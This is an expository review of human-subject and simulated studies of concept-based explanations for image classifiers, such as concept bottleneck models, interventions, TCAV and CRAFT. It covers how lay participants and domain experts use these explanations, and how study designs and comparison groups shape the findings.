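# Human-subject studies of concept-based explanations: whether lay users and domain experts benefit

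## Concept explanations, interventions and what a study can measure

Concept-based explanations describe a machine-learning model's prediction in terms of concepts, which are properties that people can name and check in the input. A model that sorts photographs of birds computes its answer from pixel values, but a list of influential pixels is of little use to a birdwatcher. If the screen lists "striped chest" and "white throat" as concepts the model detected, she can check the photograph for them. In medicine, the concepts might be bone spurs on a knee x-ray, or microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the blood vessels) in a photograph of the retina. A concept explanation shows which concepts the model detected, or how much each one counts towards the prediction.

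Developers hope that people who see concept explanations will understand a model better, notice when it depends on something it should not, and make better decisions with its help. These are claims about people, so testing the model alone cannot settle them. Researchers have tested concept explanations on paid online participants and on doctors. Their results conflict in places, partly because they measured different outcomes, recruited different groups and compared the explanations with different alternatives.

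### Concept bottleneck models and interventions

The most direct way to get a concept explanation is to build the model around concepts. Researchers had tried this by 2009 for recognising faces and animals, but ordinary neural networks soon became more accurate. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived the idea with modern networks in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, which gave the approach its current name.

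A concept bottleneck model (CBM) has two parts. The concept predictor g takes an input x, such as a photograph, and returns a list of numbers c = g(x), one for each concept. The label predictor f takes only that list and returns the label y = f(c). The list is the bottleneck because the photograph can affect the label only through it. Developers train the model on examples annotated with both the concepts and the final label, but the trained model needs only the image. Koh and colleagues used 112 yes-or-no attributes to tell 200 bird species apart, and 10 clinical variables to grade arthritis in knee x-rays.

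In an intervention, the user overwrites one or more of the concept values in c, and the model recomputes y from the altered list. The photograph does not change, and g does not run again.

As an invented example, suppose that f adds three weighted concepts and a constant, and that a score above zero means species A and a score below zero means species B. The weights are +2.0 for a striped chest, +0.5 for a white throat and −1.5 for a crested head, and the constant is −1.0. For one photograph, g returns 0.1 for striped chest, 1 for white throat and 0 for crested head. The score is 2.0 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1 − 1.5 × 0 − 1.0 = −0.3, so the model's label is B.

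| | Striped chest | White throat | Crested head | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own readings | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | −0.3 | B |
| User sets striped chest to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | +1.5 | A |
| User sets white throat to 0 instead | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | −0.8 | B |

If the bird does have a striped chest, the first correction repairs the reading that mattered and the label flips. Now suppose that the user overlooks the chest but notices, correctly, that the throat is not white. Her correction is just as true, yet the label stays at B and the score moves further from A. So a corrected concept can leave the label unchanged, and a true correction can even push the score the wrong way while another error remains. Mistaken edits have the same force as sound ones. If she fixes the chest and then wrongly marks the head as crested, the score falls from +1.5 to exactly 0, on the boundary between the species.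 (The concept names are real: Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, used them to separate two species of sparrow.)

An intervention changes a number inside the model, not the bird or the patient. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which may accompany arthritis without causing it. Correcting the model's value for swelling can improve its arthritis grade, but removing the patient's swelling would not cure the arthritis.

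A concept's name may also be misleading. Developers train g so that one of its outputs matches the annotation "striped chest", but the output may track something else that often appears with striped chests. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) traced concept values back to the input and found that they did not correspond to anything meaningful there. Koh and colleagues recommend checking how accurately a model predicts its concepts on images not used in training, but acknowledge that a model that relies on the wrong features can still score well if the test images are skewed. A participant can check the listed concepts against the photograph, but the list doesn't show how the model arrived at them.

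Some later variants of the concept bottleneck model let information beyond the named concepts influence the label. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes one such design. This can improve accuracy, but the displayed concepts then account for only part of the prediction, and a user who corrects all of them may still get a label she cannot explain.

### Explaining a model that has no bottleneck

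Most models in use were not built around concepts, so researchers compute post-hoc concept explanations after training. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known method, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). The paper's running example is whether a network's "zebra" output depends on stripes.

The analyst first collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. In one of their tests, about 30 pictures of a concept were enough. She runs both sets through the network and records the activations, which are the numbers the network produces at a chosen layer. A linear classifier then learns to separate the striped activations from the random ones. The concept's vector v is perpendicular to the boundary between them and points towards the striped side.

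In the second half of the method, the analyst computes the slope of the zebra score for each zebra photograph as the activations move a tiny step along the stripe direction v. This slope is the sensitivity S(x) = ∇h(a) · v, where a is the photograph's activations at that layer and h is the part of the network that turns them into the zebra score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which S(x) is positive. If the zebra score rises along v for 90 photographs out of 100, TCAV is 0.9. Only the sign of S(x) counts, so 0.9 could reflect a strong dependence on stripes or a weak one that is nearly always in the same direction.

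Any set of pictures will yield some vector, even if the pictures have nothing in common. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times, with different random pictures, and keep the concept only if its scores differ reliably from 0.5. For zebras, this check eliminated a high score for "dotted" in one layer and left "striped" as the most important concept.

TCAV describes a whole class, whereas a CBM gives readings for a single case. An auditor can learn from TCAV that stripes matter to "zebra" in general, but not whether they determined how the model classified a particular picture. TCAV also covers only the concepts that somebody thought to test. For both reasons, it suits inspecting a model better than helping with one diagnosis.

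TCAV also gives users no way to intervene on a model. Kim and colleagues applied it to a model that grades diabetic eye disease and found that the grade "mild" was sensitive to a sign that doctors associate with a more severe grade. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to give that sign less weight, but TCAV does not allow this. Koh and colleagues explain that even when a direction predicts a concept well, it is unclear how to alter the activations so that only this concept changes. They also found that linear classifiers of this kind recovered bird attributes from an ordinary network with about 9% errors, against about 3% for their CBMs. The difference between TCAV and CBMs has since narrowed because, according to *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, developers can now convert one layer of a finished network into a concept bottleneck with a fairly small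 set of annotated examples.

### Lay people, experts and two kinds of expertise

Studies often describe their participants as "novices" or "experts" without saying in what subject. In *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) object to placing people on a single scale. They separate knowledge of machine learning, knowledge of the field the model's data come from, and knowledge of the wider social setting. Within each, they distinguish textbook theory, practical skill with tools and personal experience. A dermatologist can have all three for skin lesions and none for neural networks.

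In this report, a domain expert is someone with professional training in the task, and a lay participant is someone without it, whatever they know about AI. For example, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. The model they had to judge sorted dogs by breed, so that experience did not make them domain experts.

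Expertise in the task probably matters more for concept explanations than for most other kinds, because the user has to check the concepts. Koh and colleagues suggest that interventions should be particularly useful where a concept is easier to identify than the label, as a bird's wing colour is easier to identify than its exact species. Lay people can check wing colour but not whether the joint space in an x-ray is too narrow. A radiologist can check the joint space, but she may also be able to grade the x-ray without help, in which case the explanation adds less. A finding about one group is therefore weak evidence about the other. Task expertise and AI expertise also overlap somewhat. Suresh and colleagues cite interviews in which medical practitioners wanted a primer on AI but already knew from other clinical technology not to expect perfect output.

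Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, introduced the classification of evaluations that most later work follows. In application-grounded evaluation, domain experts do the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses, or a shortened version of it. In human-grounded evaluation, lay people do a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one. Human-grounded evaluation is cheaper, allows much larger samples, and suits general questions, such as which explanations people can follow under time pressure. A third type involves no people and relies on a formal proxy for explanation quality. The interventions that Koh and colleagues ran are close to this third type, since a program supplied the true concept values in place of a user.

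A study's claim should match its evaluation. An online experiment with two sparrow species can support a claim about lay people and a few visible features, but not one about radiologists, however many people take part. A study with twenty radiologists has the right people but may be too small to detect a modest effect. If the radiologists see only images on a screen, without the patient's history, they are also doing only part of their job.

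### What the outcomes can show

Doshi-Velez and Kim list two ways to test whether people can predict a model. In forward simulation, participants see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output. For the invented bird above, the right answer is B, even if the bird belongs to species A. In counterfactual simulation, participants say what would change the output. For this bird, the striped-chest reading would have to rise above 0.25, because the other two readings already favour A as much as they can. Success on either test is evidence that people have learned how the concepts lead to the label. It doesn't show that they can tell when the label is wrong, because a person could predict every one of the model's mistakes and still accept the wrong labels as correct.

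To test whether explanations help people find bias, researchers need a model with a known fault. Adebayo and colleagues made such models by adding a cue, such as stripes or a blurred background, to the training images of one class. They asked participants how strongly they would recommend each model for use, on a scale from 1 to 5. A useful explanation should lower the rating of the faulty model without changing the rating of a sound one. A study therefore needs both models to distinguish participants who noticed the fault from those who became suspicious of every model. It also matters whether the researchers tell participants which cue to look for, because this makes the fault much easier to find.

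Team accuracy, the share of correct final decisions by people who have the model's help, is closest to what a hospital or a bank would care about. It should be compared with the accuracy of the person alone and of the model alone. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, reexamined studies that had reported gains from explanations. In one, on spotting deceptive reviews, people were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the model's help. The model alone scored 87.0%, so decisions would have been more accurate without the people. Bansal and colleagues reserve the term complementary performance for teams that beat both the person and the model. They then ran experiments with 1,626 participants and a model about as accurate as they were. The teams beat both, but explanations (highlighted words or short written justifications, not concepts) added no significant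 gain over showing the model's label and its confidence. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) still describes complementary performance as elusive.

The explanations failed to help because they made people accept the model's answer more often whether or not it was right. Agreement with the model, which some studies treat as a sign of trust, is therefore hard to interpret. Suppose the model is right on eight of ten cases, each with two possible labels. Someone who follows it on those eight and overrules it on the other two agrees with it 80% of the time and gets every case right. Someone who follows it on both of its errors and overrules it on two cases where it was correct also agrees 80% of the time, but gets only 60% of the cases right. To detect overreliance, meaning that people follow the model when it is wrong, a study has to include cases that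 the model gets wrong and report the results for them separately.

Ratings are the easiest outcome to collect. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), which reports one study with lay people and one with experts, asked both groups to rate statements such as "I understood the explanations within the context of my work". Such ratings measure perceived understanding and bear on whether people would tolerate a tool in daily use, but they are poor evidence that anybody has understood the model. Kim and colleagues asked 50 online workers to judge from saliency maps, which highlight influential pixels, whether a network relied more on a picture or on its caption. The workers judged correctly 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and they were very confident roughly as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

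Where participants can edit the concepts, researchers also count the edits. The count shows whether people use the editing feature, but not whether they benefit from it.

### Why the comparison groups matter

People who receive a concept explanation almost always see the model's predicted label too. Suppose they get 70% of cases right on their own and 80% with both the label and the concepts. The label alone might account for the whole ten-point gain. To check this, a study needs a label-only condition, in which participants see the label without an explanation. If that group also scores 80%, the concepts added nothing to accuracy.

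*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) defines the behavioural value of an explanation as the average difference in accuracy between people with it and people without it. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) found no such gain when it reanalysed data from expert dermatologists, who did no better with advice and an explanation than with advice alone. This finding required an advice-only condition.

A study also needs an unaided group as well as a label-only group. If people score 78% with the label, 82% with the label and concepts, and 85% unaided, the concepts add four points, but people would still have done better without the system. The unaided condition reveals this and shows how much room for improvement the task left. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) cites several studies in which explanations raised accuracy, some relative to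 the prediction alone and others relative to no assistance. These are different findings, though people tend to describe both as "explanations improve accuracy".

Testing interventions requires one more group, which sees the concepts but cannot edit them. Without this group, researchers cannot tell whether a gain came from editing the concepts or just from reading them. Bogani and colleagues used all four conditions in their 2026 experiments. They point out that the expert study in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* had none of the three comparison groups, so its results cannot separate the effects of the label, the concepts and the editing.

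Comparison with even a good label-only condition can slightly overstate the benefit of concepts. In the invented example, a display of each concept's contribution would also reveal that the score was −0.3, a close call, which people couldn't learn from the label "B" alone. Some of what people gain from such a display might come from knowing that the prediction was uncertain, which they could have learned from a single confidence figure. Bansal and colleagues gave their comparison group that figure.

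## Tests of interventions with simulated users

In their tests of interventions, Koh and colleagues replaced the user with a program they call an oracle, which looks up the recorded value of any concept in the dataset. The results are good evidence about models, but they are evidence about people only to the extent that people behave like the oracle.

### Replacing the model's concepts with the recorded ones

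The researchers first measure the model's error on a set of test images. A program then replaces one of the model's predicted concept values per image with the recorded value, whether or not the prediction was wrong. The model recomputes its labels, and the researchers measure the error again. They repeat this with two concepts, then three, until the program has replaced them all.

For the knee x-rays, the label was a severity grade from 0 to 3, computed from ten concepts. Koh and colleagues fixed the order of correction in advance by correcting each concept alone on a separate set of x-rays and ranking the ten by how much the error fell. Correcting the top two concepts reduced the root-mean-square error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. This error is roughly how far a typical prediction lies from the true grade.

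For the birds, the program corrected whole groups of attributes at once, since a person who sees a red wing also knows that it isn't black. It took the groups in random order. Before any correction, the models misidentified between 20% and 24% of the test birds, depending on the training method. This error fell substantially, but only after the program had corrected several groups.

Correct values did not help every model. One knee model, trained with little weight on concept accuracy, became slightly worse when it received the true values. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) found that a CBM's error can rise as the program corrects more concepts. The paper's explanation is that the concept values also carry other information about the image, and overwriting them removes information that the label predictor may rely on.

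Researchers still run tests of this kind and often call them "human intervention". In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), a program raised the values of all the concepts that the dataset lists as present, and accuracy on birds went from 76.5% to 83.2%. The edits fixed 61% of the model's errors but also changed about 10% of its correct predictions. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports gains of 12 to 14 percentage points from adding a single concept to the model's description of an image, but the program had to know the image's true class to choose that concept.

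The 2020 bird test has a milder form of the same problem. Each original annotation came from one online worker who was not a bird expert, so the annotations were noisy, and workers disagreed about whether a belly was "red" or "rufous". Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species and gave every bird of that species the same values. When the program "corrected" a test bird's wing colour, it looked up the typical colour for the bird's species, which the model was supposed to identify. It did not do this for parts hidden in the photograph.

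The knee test is closer to real use. A single radiologist had read most of the concepts, while the severity grade came from two readers, with a third for certain disagreements. Based on the results, Koh and colleagues suggest that one radiologist working with the model might outperform either alone, but they add that showing this would require careful human studies. However, the people who compiled the x-rays had assessed most of the concepts only in patients who met a standard threshold for arthritis in at least one knee at some visit. The researchers filled in zeros for everyone else, so some of the "true" values did not come from a reading.

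To match the oracle, a real user would have to know the correct value of a concept, be certain of it, choose concepts whose correction helps, and accept the model's new label. Koh and colleagues call the bird results optimistic because they assume that experts never misidentify a concept.

### Whether people know the right value, and how sure they are

Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, collected answers of the kind real users might give. They recruited 89 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person described two bird photographs on all 28 groups of attributes, such as wing colour and bill shape, which yielded 4,984 answers. Participants ticked every value they thought plausible and dragged a bar for each to show how probable it was. For example, a participant could put 70% on a dagger-shaped bill and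 30% on a pointed one. Participants saw no model output, so the experiment shows how well people can supply concept values, but not how they would use an editable display.

Most participants were reasonably well calibrated, meaning that the values they called 70% likely were right about 70% of the time. A few were very poorly calibrated. Even the good scores are somewhat inflated, because participants got credit for the many obviously absent values, such as purple plumage. On average, participants gave too little probability to unlikely values and too much to likely ones. Their most common answers were 0 and 100, with another peak at 50, where the bar started. Collins and colleagues suspect that people rounded their answers to save effort.

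Two features of the study could make people look less accurate than they are. About half of the photographs were ones that the models consistently got wrong, so they were probably harder than average, although these are also the cases in which a user would most need to intervene. The researchers also scored answers against averages for the species, so a participant who correctly described an unusual individual would have lost marks.

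Collins and colleagues then fed the answers into trained models. They mainly used concept embedding models, a variant of the CBM that represents each concept by a list of numbers instead of one. In principle, a model can accept an uncertain answer. In the invented sparrow example, a user who thinks a striped chest is 60% likely could enter 0.6, and the score would be 2.0 × 0.6 + 0.5 − 1.0 = +0.7, which still gives species A. The trained networks handled such answers less well. Some people's answers corrected a wrong classification, but others made a right one wrong. The researchers also tried a selection program that knew the true species and everyone's answers in advance and always used the most helpful answer next. Accuracy rose quickly at first, but the answers left until last lowered it again. Ordinary CBMs performed worse with these answers than the embedding models did.

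The workers who first annotated the bird photographs had expressed doubt more simply, by marking their answers "guessing", "probably" or "definitely". These labels must be converted to numbers before a model can use them, and nobody knows what number a worker meant by "probably". Collins and colleagues tried several, and the choice sometimes changed accuracy dramatically. They also compared one worker's answers for one photograph with answers averaged over the species, which is close to what the 2020 oracle supplied. The averaged answers gave markedly higher accuracy, so the 2020 results probably overstate what a single lay annotator's corrections would achieve.

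Sometimes a person's answer refers to an attribute that the model doesn't include. Koh and colleagues reduced the bird dataset's 312 attributes to 112 by dropping the rare ones, and most later work on the dataset does the same. Participants in the 2023 study assigned a substantial share of their probability to attributes that this step removes.

All of this concerns lay people and birds. A radiologist would presumably be surer about a bone spur than an online worker is about the colour of a bird's upperparts. But training doesn't remove doubt that comes from the picture itself, such as when grass covers the bird's belly.

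### Which concepts people choose, and what they do with the new label

The bird model has 28 groups of attributes, and few users would check them all. *Selective Concept Models* (Barker, Collins and colleagues, 2023), by some of the same researchers, tested which ones people would pick. Thirty participants from the United States, also recruited through Prolific, each saw 30 bird photographs and ticked the attributes they considered relevant to identifying the species. Among people who judged the same photograph, the number of attributes ticked differed by 9.6 on average.

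To score the selections, the researchers built a model that can predict the species from any subset of the 28 groups. It receives the values of the chosen groups and a list of which groups were chosen, so it can distinguish an absent feature from an unused one. They compared the participants' choices with random ones and with those of an algorithm that starts from all 28 groups and repeatedly drops the one whose removal leaves the model least uncertain about the species.

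| Groups used | Chosen by the algorithm | Chosen at random | Chosen by participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 71.1% | 26.9% | 18.9% |
| 6 | 75.5% | 55.5% | 42.7% |
| 12 | 75.8% | 71.3% | 53.0% |

With all 28 groups, the model was right 75.3% of the time, so six well-chosen groups were enough. Participants' choices did worse than choosing groups at random. The difference was within the variation between repeated runs at three groups, but far outside it at twelve. Participants favoured general properties such as shape and bill length, which the algorithm seldom chose. They rarely ticked nape colour or under-tail colour, and some said they struggled to understand such terms.

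This is weaker evidence about interventions than it may seem, mainly because the participants chose attributes for the model to use and did not correct any. A user looking at a list of concept values can see when one is wrong, which these participants could not do. People do seem to use that information. When Bogani and colleagues let participants edit a model's concepts, the odds that someone made an edit were about five times as high when the model had the concepts wrong as when it had them right. Barker and colleagues also point out that their score measures how informative the attributes are to the model, and that different attributes might help a person who is identifying the bird herself. They add that their participants were not necessarily bird experts.

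The study shows that lay people have a poor idea of which concepts strongly affect the model's output. A user with time for only two or three corrections would need to know which concepts those are, but the study does not show that people would choose the wrong ones to correct.

Neither experiment tests the last assumption, that the user accepts the new label. The participants never saw a label, and the simulated tests count the model's recomputed label as the final answer. A real user may keep her own opinion after correcting the concepts, which could make the final decision better or worse. She may also not intend her edit as a correction. In the expert study in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, only about half of the edits corrected errors. The rest adjusted features, and a user who makes such an adjustment need not believe the resulting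 label.

### Methods that allow for a mistaken human

One response is to train the model on imperfect concept values. Collins and colleagues found that models trained on uncertain annotations handled uncertain answers better, provided that the training values were not too vague. This training reduced but did not eliminate the harm from real participants' answers. By contrast, Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, report that even moderate errors in the concept annotations make a model less accurate and interventions on it less effective.

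In *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025) have the model, rather than the person, start the intervention. They object that the usual approach relies on a person who notices when a correction is needed and always gets it right. In their design, the model can defer on any concept or on the final label, passing the question to the human instead of giving a value.

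The model learns when to defer from training examples that include the human's own answers, mistakes and all. An answer from the model costs 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong. Deferring costs λ, a fixed charge for the person's time, plus 1 if the person is wrong. The model should therefore defer a concept when

P(model wrong) > λ + P(human wrong).

Suppose that λ is 0.1 and that the person misjudges bill shapes like this one 20% of the time. Deferring then has an expected cost of 0.3, so it pays only if the model's own chance of error is above 30%. For wing colour, on which the same person never errs, the threshold is 10%. (Training cannot minimise this cost directly. Pugnana and colleagues use a smoother substitute and prove that, under certain conditions, minimising it also minimises the original.)

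In this approach, the user does not choose the concepts and is not assumed to be always right. In one example, a photograph of a sparrow partly hidden by grass, the model deferred 5 of its 112 concepts to a simulated human, who got some of them wrong. Even so, the label was right with the five answers and would have been wrong without them.

No live participants took part in these experiments. The researchers used three datasets:

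- On artificial data, the "expert" was a program that gave the right answer 100%, 80% or 60% of the time.
- On a set of 10,000 small photographs of animals and vehicles, the human labels were real, since people had supplied them for an earlier project. The researchers had no human answers for the concepts and assumed that these would be perfect.
- On the birds, they generated the concept answers at random from the uncertainty that the original annotators had recorded, and assumed that the human always knew the species.

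The bird results are the most relevant because they are the only ones in which the simulated human made realistic mistakes about concepts. The model that could defer both concepts and labels did no better than a version that could defer only labels. Pugnana and colleagues conclude that there is no advantage in passing concepts to people who may be wrong about them. That is probably too strong as a general claim, because their simulated human was always right about the species, which made deferring the label more useful than deferring concepts. Still, the result is very different from the one in 2020, and the main change was that the simulated human could make mistakes.

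A further difficulty with real people is that their error rates may change once the method is in use. The model learns a person's error rates from her earlier answers on ordinary cases, but it will then send her mostly cases that are hard for the model, and she will know that. She might take more care or she might guess, and we can't tell which from stored answers.

### What a simulated user can establish

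Simulated interventions show how a model's label changes when its concept values are corrected, which is worth checking before recruiting participants. If correct values make the label less accurate, as they did for one of the knee models, then even users who understand the concepts perfectly will make it less accurate. Simulations can also compare training methods on thousands of images, which would be impractical with doctors.

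Tests with simulated users cannot establish whether real people would supply the same concept values. Real users might do better or worse than the simulation, so its accuracy isn't quite an upper limit. In the bird study, the program corrected groups of concepts in random order, and Koh and colleagues think many of its corrections were irrelevant to the image. An experienced birder who started with the wing features the model had misread might gain more from one correction than the program did from several, and she could also overrule a label she knew to be wrong. A lay user might be too confident and correct the wrong concepts. To find out how far real users depart from the simulation, and in which direction, researchers have to give people a model whose concepts they can edit and score their decisions.

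## Experiments in which people predict the model's output

To correct a model's concepts sensibly, users need some idea of how those concepts lead to the label. Researchers test this understanding with forward simulation, in which participants predict the model's label, whether or not that label is correct.

In 2022, three teams studying concept explanations asked paid online participants to predict an image classifier's output. None recruited domain experts. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, asked people to find listed objects in a photograph while the screen added up the concept weights. Dubey, Radenovic and Mahajan, in *Scalable Interpretability via Polynomials*, showed people a weighted list of concepts and no photograph. Fel, Picard and colleagues, in *CRAFT*, trained people with concept explanations and then took the explanations away.

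A high score shows that people can predict the model's output, but it doesn't show that they would make better decisions with the model's help. People can also score well without using the explanation, because a good model will usually label a photograph of a kitchen "kitchen", which anybody can predict from the photograph alone.

### Lists of 8, 16 and 32 concepts

Ramaswamy and colleagues explained a model that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They computed a post-hoc explanation by fitting a weighted sum of labelled objects, such as "bed" and "sofa", to the model's predictions. They recruited 125 paid participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk. On average, the participants rated their experience of machine learning at 2.5 out of 5.

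Each participant saw one type of explanation. Three groups got lists of 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and a fourth got sets of ten example photographs that the model puts in the same class. In the concept groups, participants marked each listed concept as present or absent in a new photograph. The screen showed a score for each of four candidate scenes and updated it with every mark. Participants then chose the scene they thought the model had predicted. The researchers used only photographs for which the correct marks would give the highest score to the scene the model predicted.

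| Explanation | Participants | Median time per photograph | Share of present concepts recognised | Accuracy in predicting the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 25 | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 25 | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 50 | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example photographs | 25 | 11.6 s | not applicable | 60.0% |

Random guessing among four scenes would give 25% accuracy. The 32-concept group judged five photographs each instead of ten, because the full set took too long and overwhelmed people.

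For the concept groups, Ramaswamy and colleagues calculated the last column by taking the scene that scored highest given each participant's marks and checking whether it matched the model's label. They did not use the participants' own final guesses. The figures therefore show how much recognition errors reduced the accuracy of the calculation. Participants who ignored the scores and named the room they saw might have done better or worse.

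Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that concepts offer little to no advantage over examples. The data fit that conclusion, but the standard deviations were large, at 23.9 points with 8 concepts and 30.2 with examples. If these describe differences between participants, the 4.8-point lead has a margin of error of about 15 points, so the study could easily have missed a useful advantage. The study also had no group without an explanation, so it did not test whether either type helped.

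In a separate part of the study, participants chose how long they wanted explanations to be: 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts. Bar charts showed what share of the model's predictions each length explained correctly, so they could weigh brevity against correctness. A third chose 16 concepts, 28% chose 8, 21% chose 32 and 6% chose 64, which leaves about 12% for 4. Some participants wanted as few concepts as possible, while others picked the most correct option they thought they could handle.

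Ramaswamy and colleagues derive an upper limit of 32 concepts from these results, based on recognition, time and preference. This limit is far below the 112 concepts in the bird model by Koh and colleagues, but well above the six that Bogani and colleagues used in their 2026 experiments. Prediction accuracy hardly changed between 8 and 32 concepts, and nobody attempted the prediction task with 64, so the study did not find a number of concepts at which accuracy drops sharply.

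The limit may also differ between groups of users. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that developers debugging a model might accept longer lists. They don't expect recognition to depend on experience with machine learning. That is plausible for beds and sofas, but for x-rays recognition would depend on medical training.

### Why long lists are hard to apply

To use a weighted list without help, a person has to recognise every concept on it and add up the weights. One of the explanations in the paper, for the label "bedroom", has 37 concepts. A bed adds 4.2 to the score, while a coffee table takes away 1.5, a sofa 1.3, a television 0.9 and a chair 0.8. Suppose that a photograph shows these five things and nothing else on the list. Leaving aside any constant, the bedroom score is

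4.2 − 1.5 − 1.3 − 0.9 − 0.8 = −0.3.

Someone who overlooks the television gets +0.6 instead. To find out whether this changes the predicted scene, she has to repeat the sum for every other candidate scene, using that scene's weights.

If a person recognises each object 71.7% of the time, as in the 8-concept group, and her errors are independent, she will find all five objects in about 19% of photographs. If she recognises each object 56.8% of the time, as in the 32-concept group, she will find all five in about 6%.

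Many of these errors have little effect, however, because 14 of the 37 concepts have weights of 0.3 or less. Missing a flower, which has a weight of 0.1, will rarely change the result. This probably helps explain why accuracy stayed level in the experiment while recognition got worse. The participants also had a screen that did the sums for all four scenes, which a person with only the list would not have.

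In another respect, their task was harder than using a concept bottleneck model. Such a model displays its own concept readings, so a user can predict the label without searching the photograph for concepts. She needs to search it only to check the readings.

### Concepts that are harder to learn than the class

Ramaswamy and colleagues also found, by testing models rather than people, that many concepts are harder to learn than the classes they explain. For each concept, they trained a linear classifier on the activations of a general-purpose image network and scored it by how well it ranked pictures with the concept above pictures without it, adjusting for how common the concept was. The median score was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scenes. The scene "bathroom" scored 43.3%, compared with 39.9% for "toilet", 18.8% for "shower" and 11.1% for "bathtub".

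Explaining a "bathroom" prediction by the presence of a toilet and bathtub suggests that the network first detects these objects and then infers the room. That is doubtful if bathrooms are easier for the network to recognise than bathtubs. The network may be using the overall look of the room, which tends to coincide with toilets and bathtubs. A participant who learned the explanation could then predict the model's output well on typical bathrooms and still be wrong about how the model works.

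The comparison somewhat favours the classes, because the scene scores came from a network trained on those scenes, whereas each concept got only a linear classifier on top of a network trained for something else. Ramaswamy and colleagues also tried the activations of a scene network and found no significant difference. For birds, they report a median of 2.3% for concepts against 65.9% for species, but this is weak evidence about a CBM's own concept predictions, which Koh and colleagues had found to be more accurate than those of such classifiers.

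The weights also depend on the photographs used to fit them. For the same model, the top concepts for "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with one collection of photographs, but plaything and road with another. A person could apply either list perfectly and still mispredict the model on a different kind of photograph. Participants did not face this problem because the researchers had removed every photograph on which the list and the model disagreed.

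### Lists that include pairs of concepts

Dubey and colleagues changed the label predictor of a bird CBM with 278 concepts. An ordinary linear predictor adds up one weighted term per concept. Theirs also has terms for pairs:

score = b + Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σ wᵢⱼ√(xᵢxⱼ),

where xᵢ is the model's reading of concept i, the w's are weights and b is a constant. A pair term is zero unless both concepts are present, so the model can give a black head extra weight only on birds with a white belly, for example. This predictor identified 77.9% of the birds correctly, compared with 74.5% for the linear one. With 278 concepts there are 38,503 possible pairs, so any list a person can read has to leave out most of them.

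The researchers recruited 150 people on Mechanical Turk for each experiment. Participants first studied eight bird photographs with their explanations. The model had classified four of the birds as species A and four as species B. Participants then saw five new explanations without the photographs and said whether the model had predicted A or B for each one. In the main comparison, every explanation listed the seven terms that contributed most to the prediction.

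Participants who saw lists with pairs were right 71% of the time, compared with 67% for those who saw the linear model's lists and 65% for those who saw lists from LIME, a post-hoc method that approximates a neural network's behaviour around a single input with a weighted sum. Guessing would give 50%. The lead over LIME is statistically clear. The lead over the linear model had a one-sided p-value of 0.038 and would not have been significant at the usual 0.05 level in a two-sided test.

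About three of the seven terms were pairs, so these participants saw roughly ten concepts instead of seven. To check whether the extra concepts explained the lead, Dubey and colleagues varied the length of the lists for both their own method and LIME. Accuracy with both methods was highest at seven terms and fell with longer lists, which is good evidence against that explanation. Ramaswamy and colleagues, however, found that accuracy stayed about the same between 8 and 32 concepts. The results may differ because Dubey's participants had to weigh the terms themselves.

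The absolute scores are less reliable, because Dubey and colleagues dropped everyone who got the first test item wrong and averaged the other four answers. If half of the participants understood the explanations perfectly and half guessed, the true average would be 75%. The filter would remove half of the guessers and none of the others, raising the average to about 83%. The researchers applied the same filter to every group, so the ranking may still be correct, but the filter probably inflated the scores of all three methods.

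The species were also easy to tell apart. One pair was the Baltimore oriole and the Pacific loon, and another was the western gull and the purple finch. A participant could picture the bird from the colours and shapes on the list and match it to the photographs she had studied, without using the weights. Each method also explained a different model, so the models' behaviour may account for part of the difference between the lists.

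### Concepts shown as fragments of pictures

CRAFT, the method Fel and colleagues tested, finds concepts without a predefined list. It cuts fragments out of the images that a network assigns to one class and records the network's activations for each fragment in a table A. It then approximates A by a product UWᵀ, where U and W have no negative entries. Each column of W is a concept, and U records how strongly each fragment expresses each concept. To rank the concepts, CRAFT randomly weakens them and measures how much the class score varies.

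The user sees each concept as a group of the image fragments that express it most strongly. For the class "chain saw", Fel and colleagues interpreted the groups as the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. CRAFT doesn't supply these names, so a group helps only if the user can work out what its fragments have in common. CRAFT can also mark where each concept appears in a photograph.

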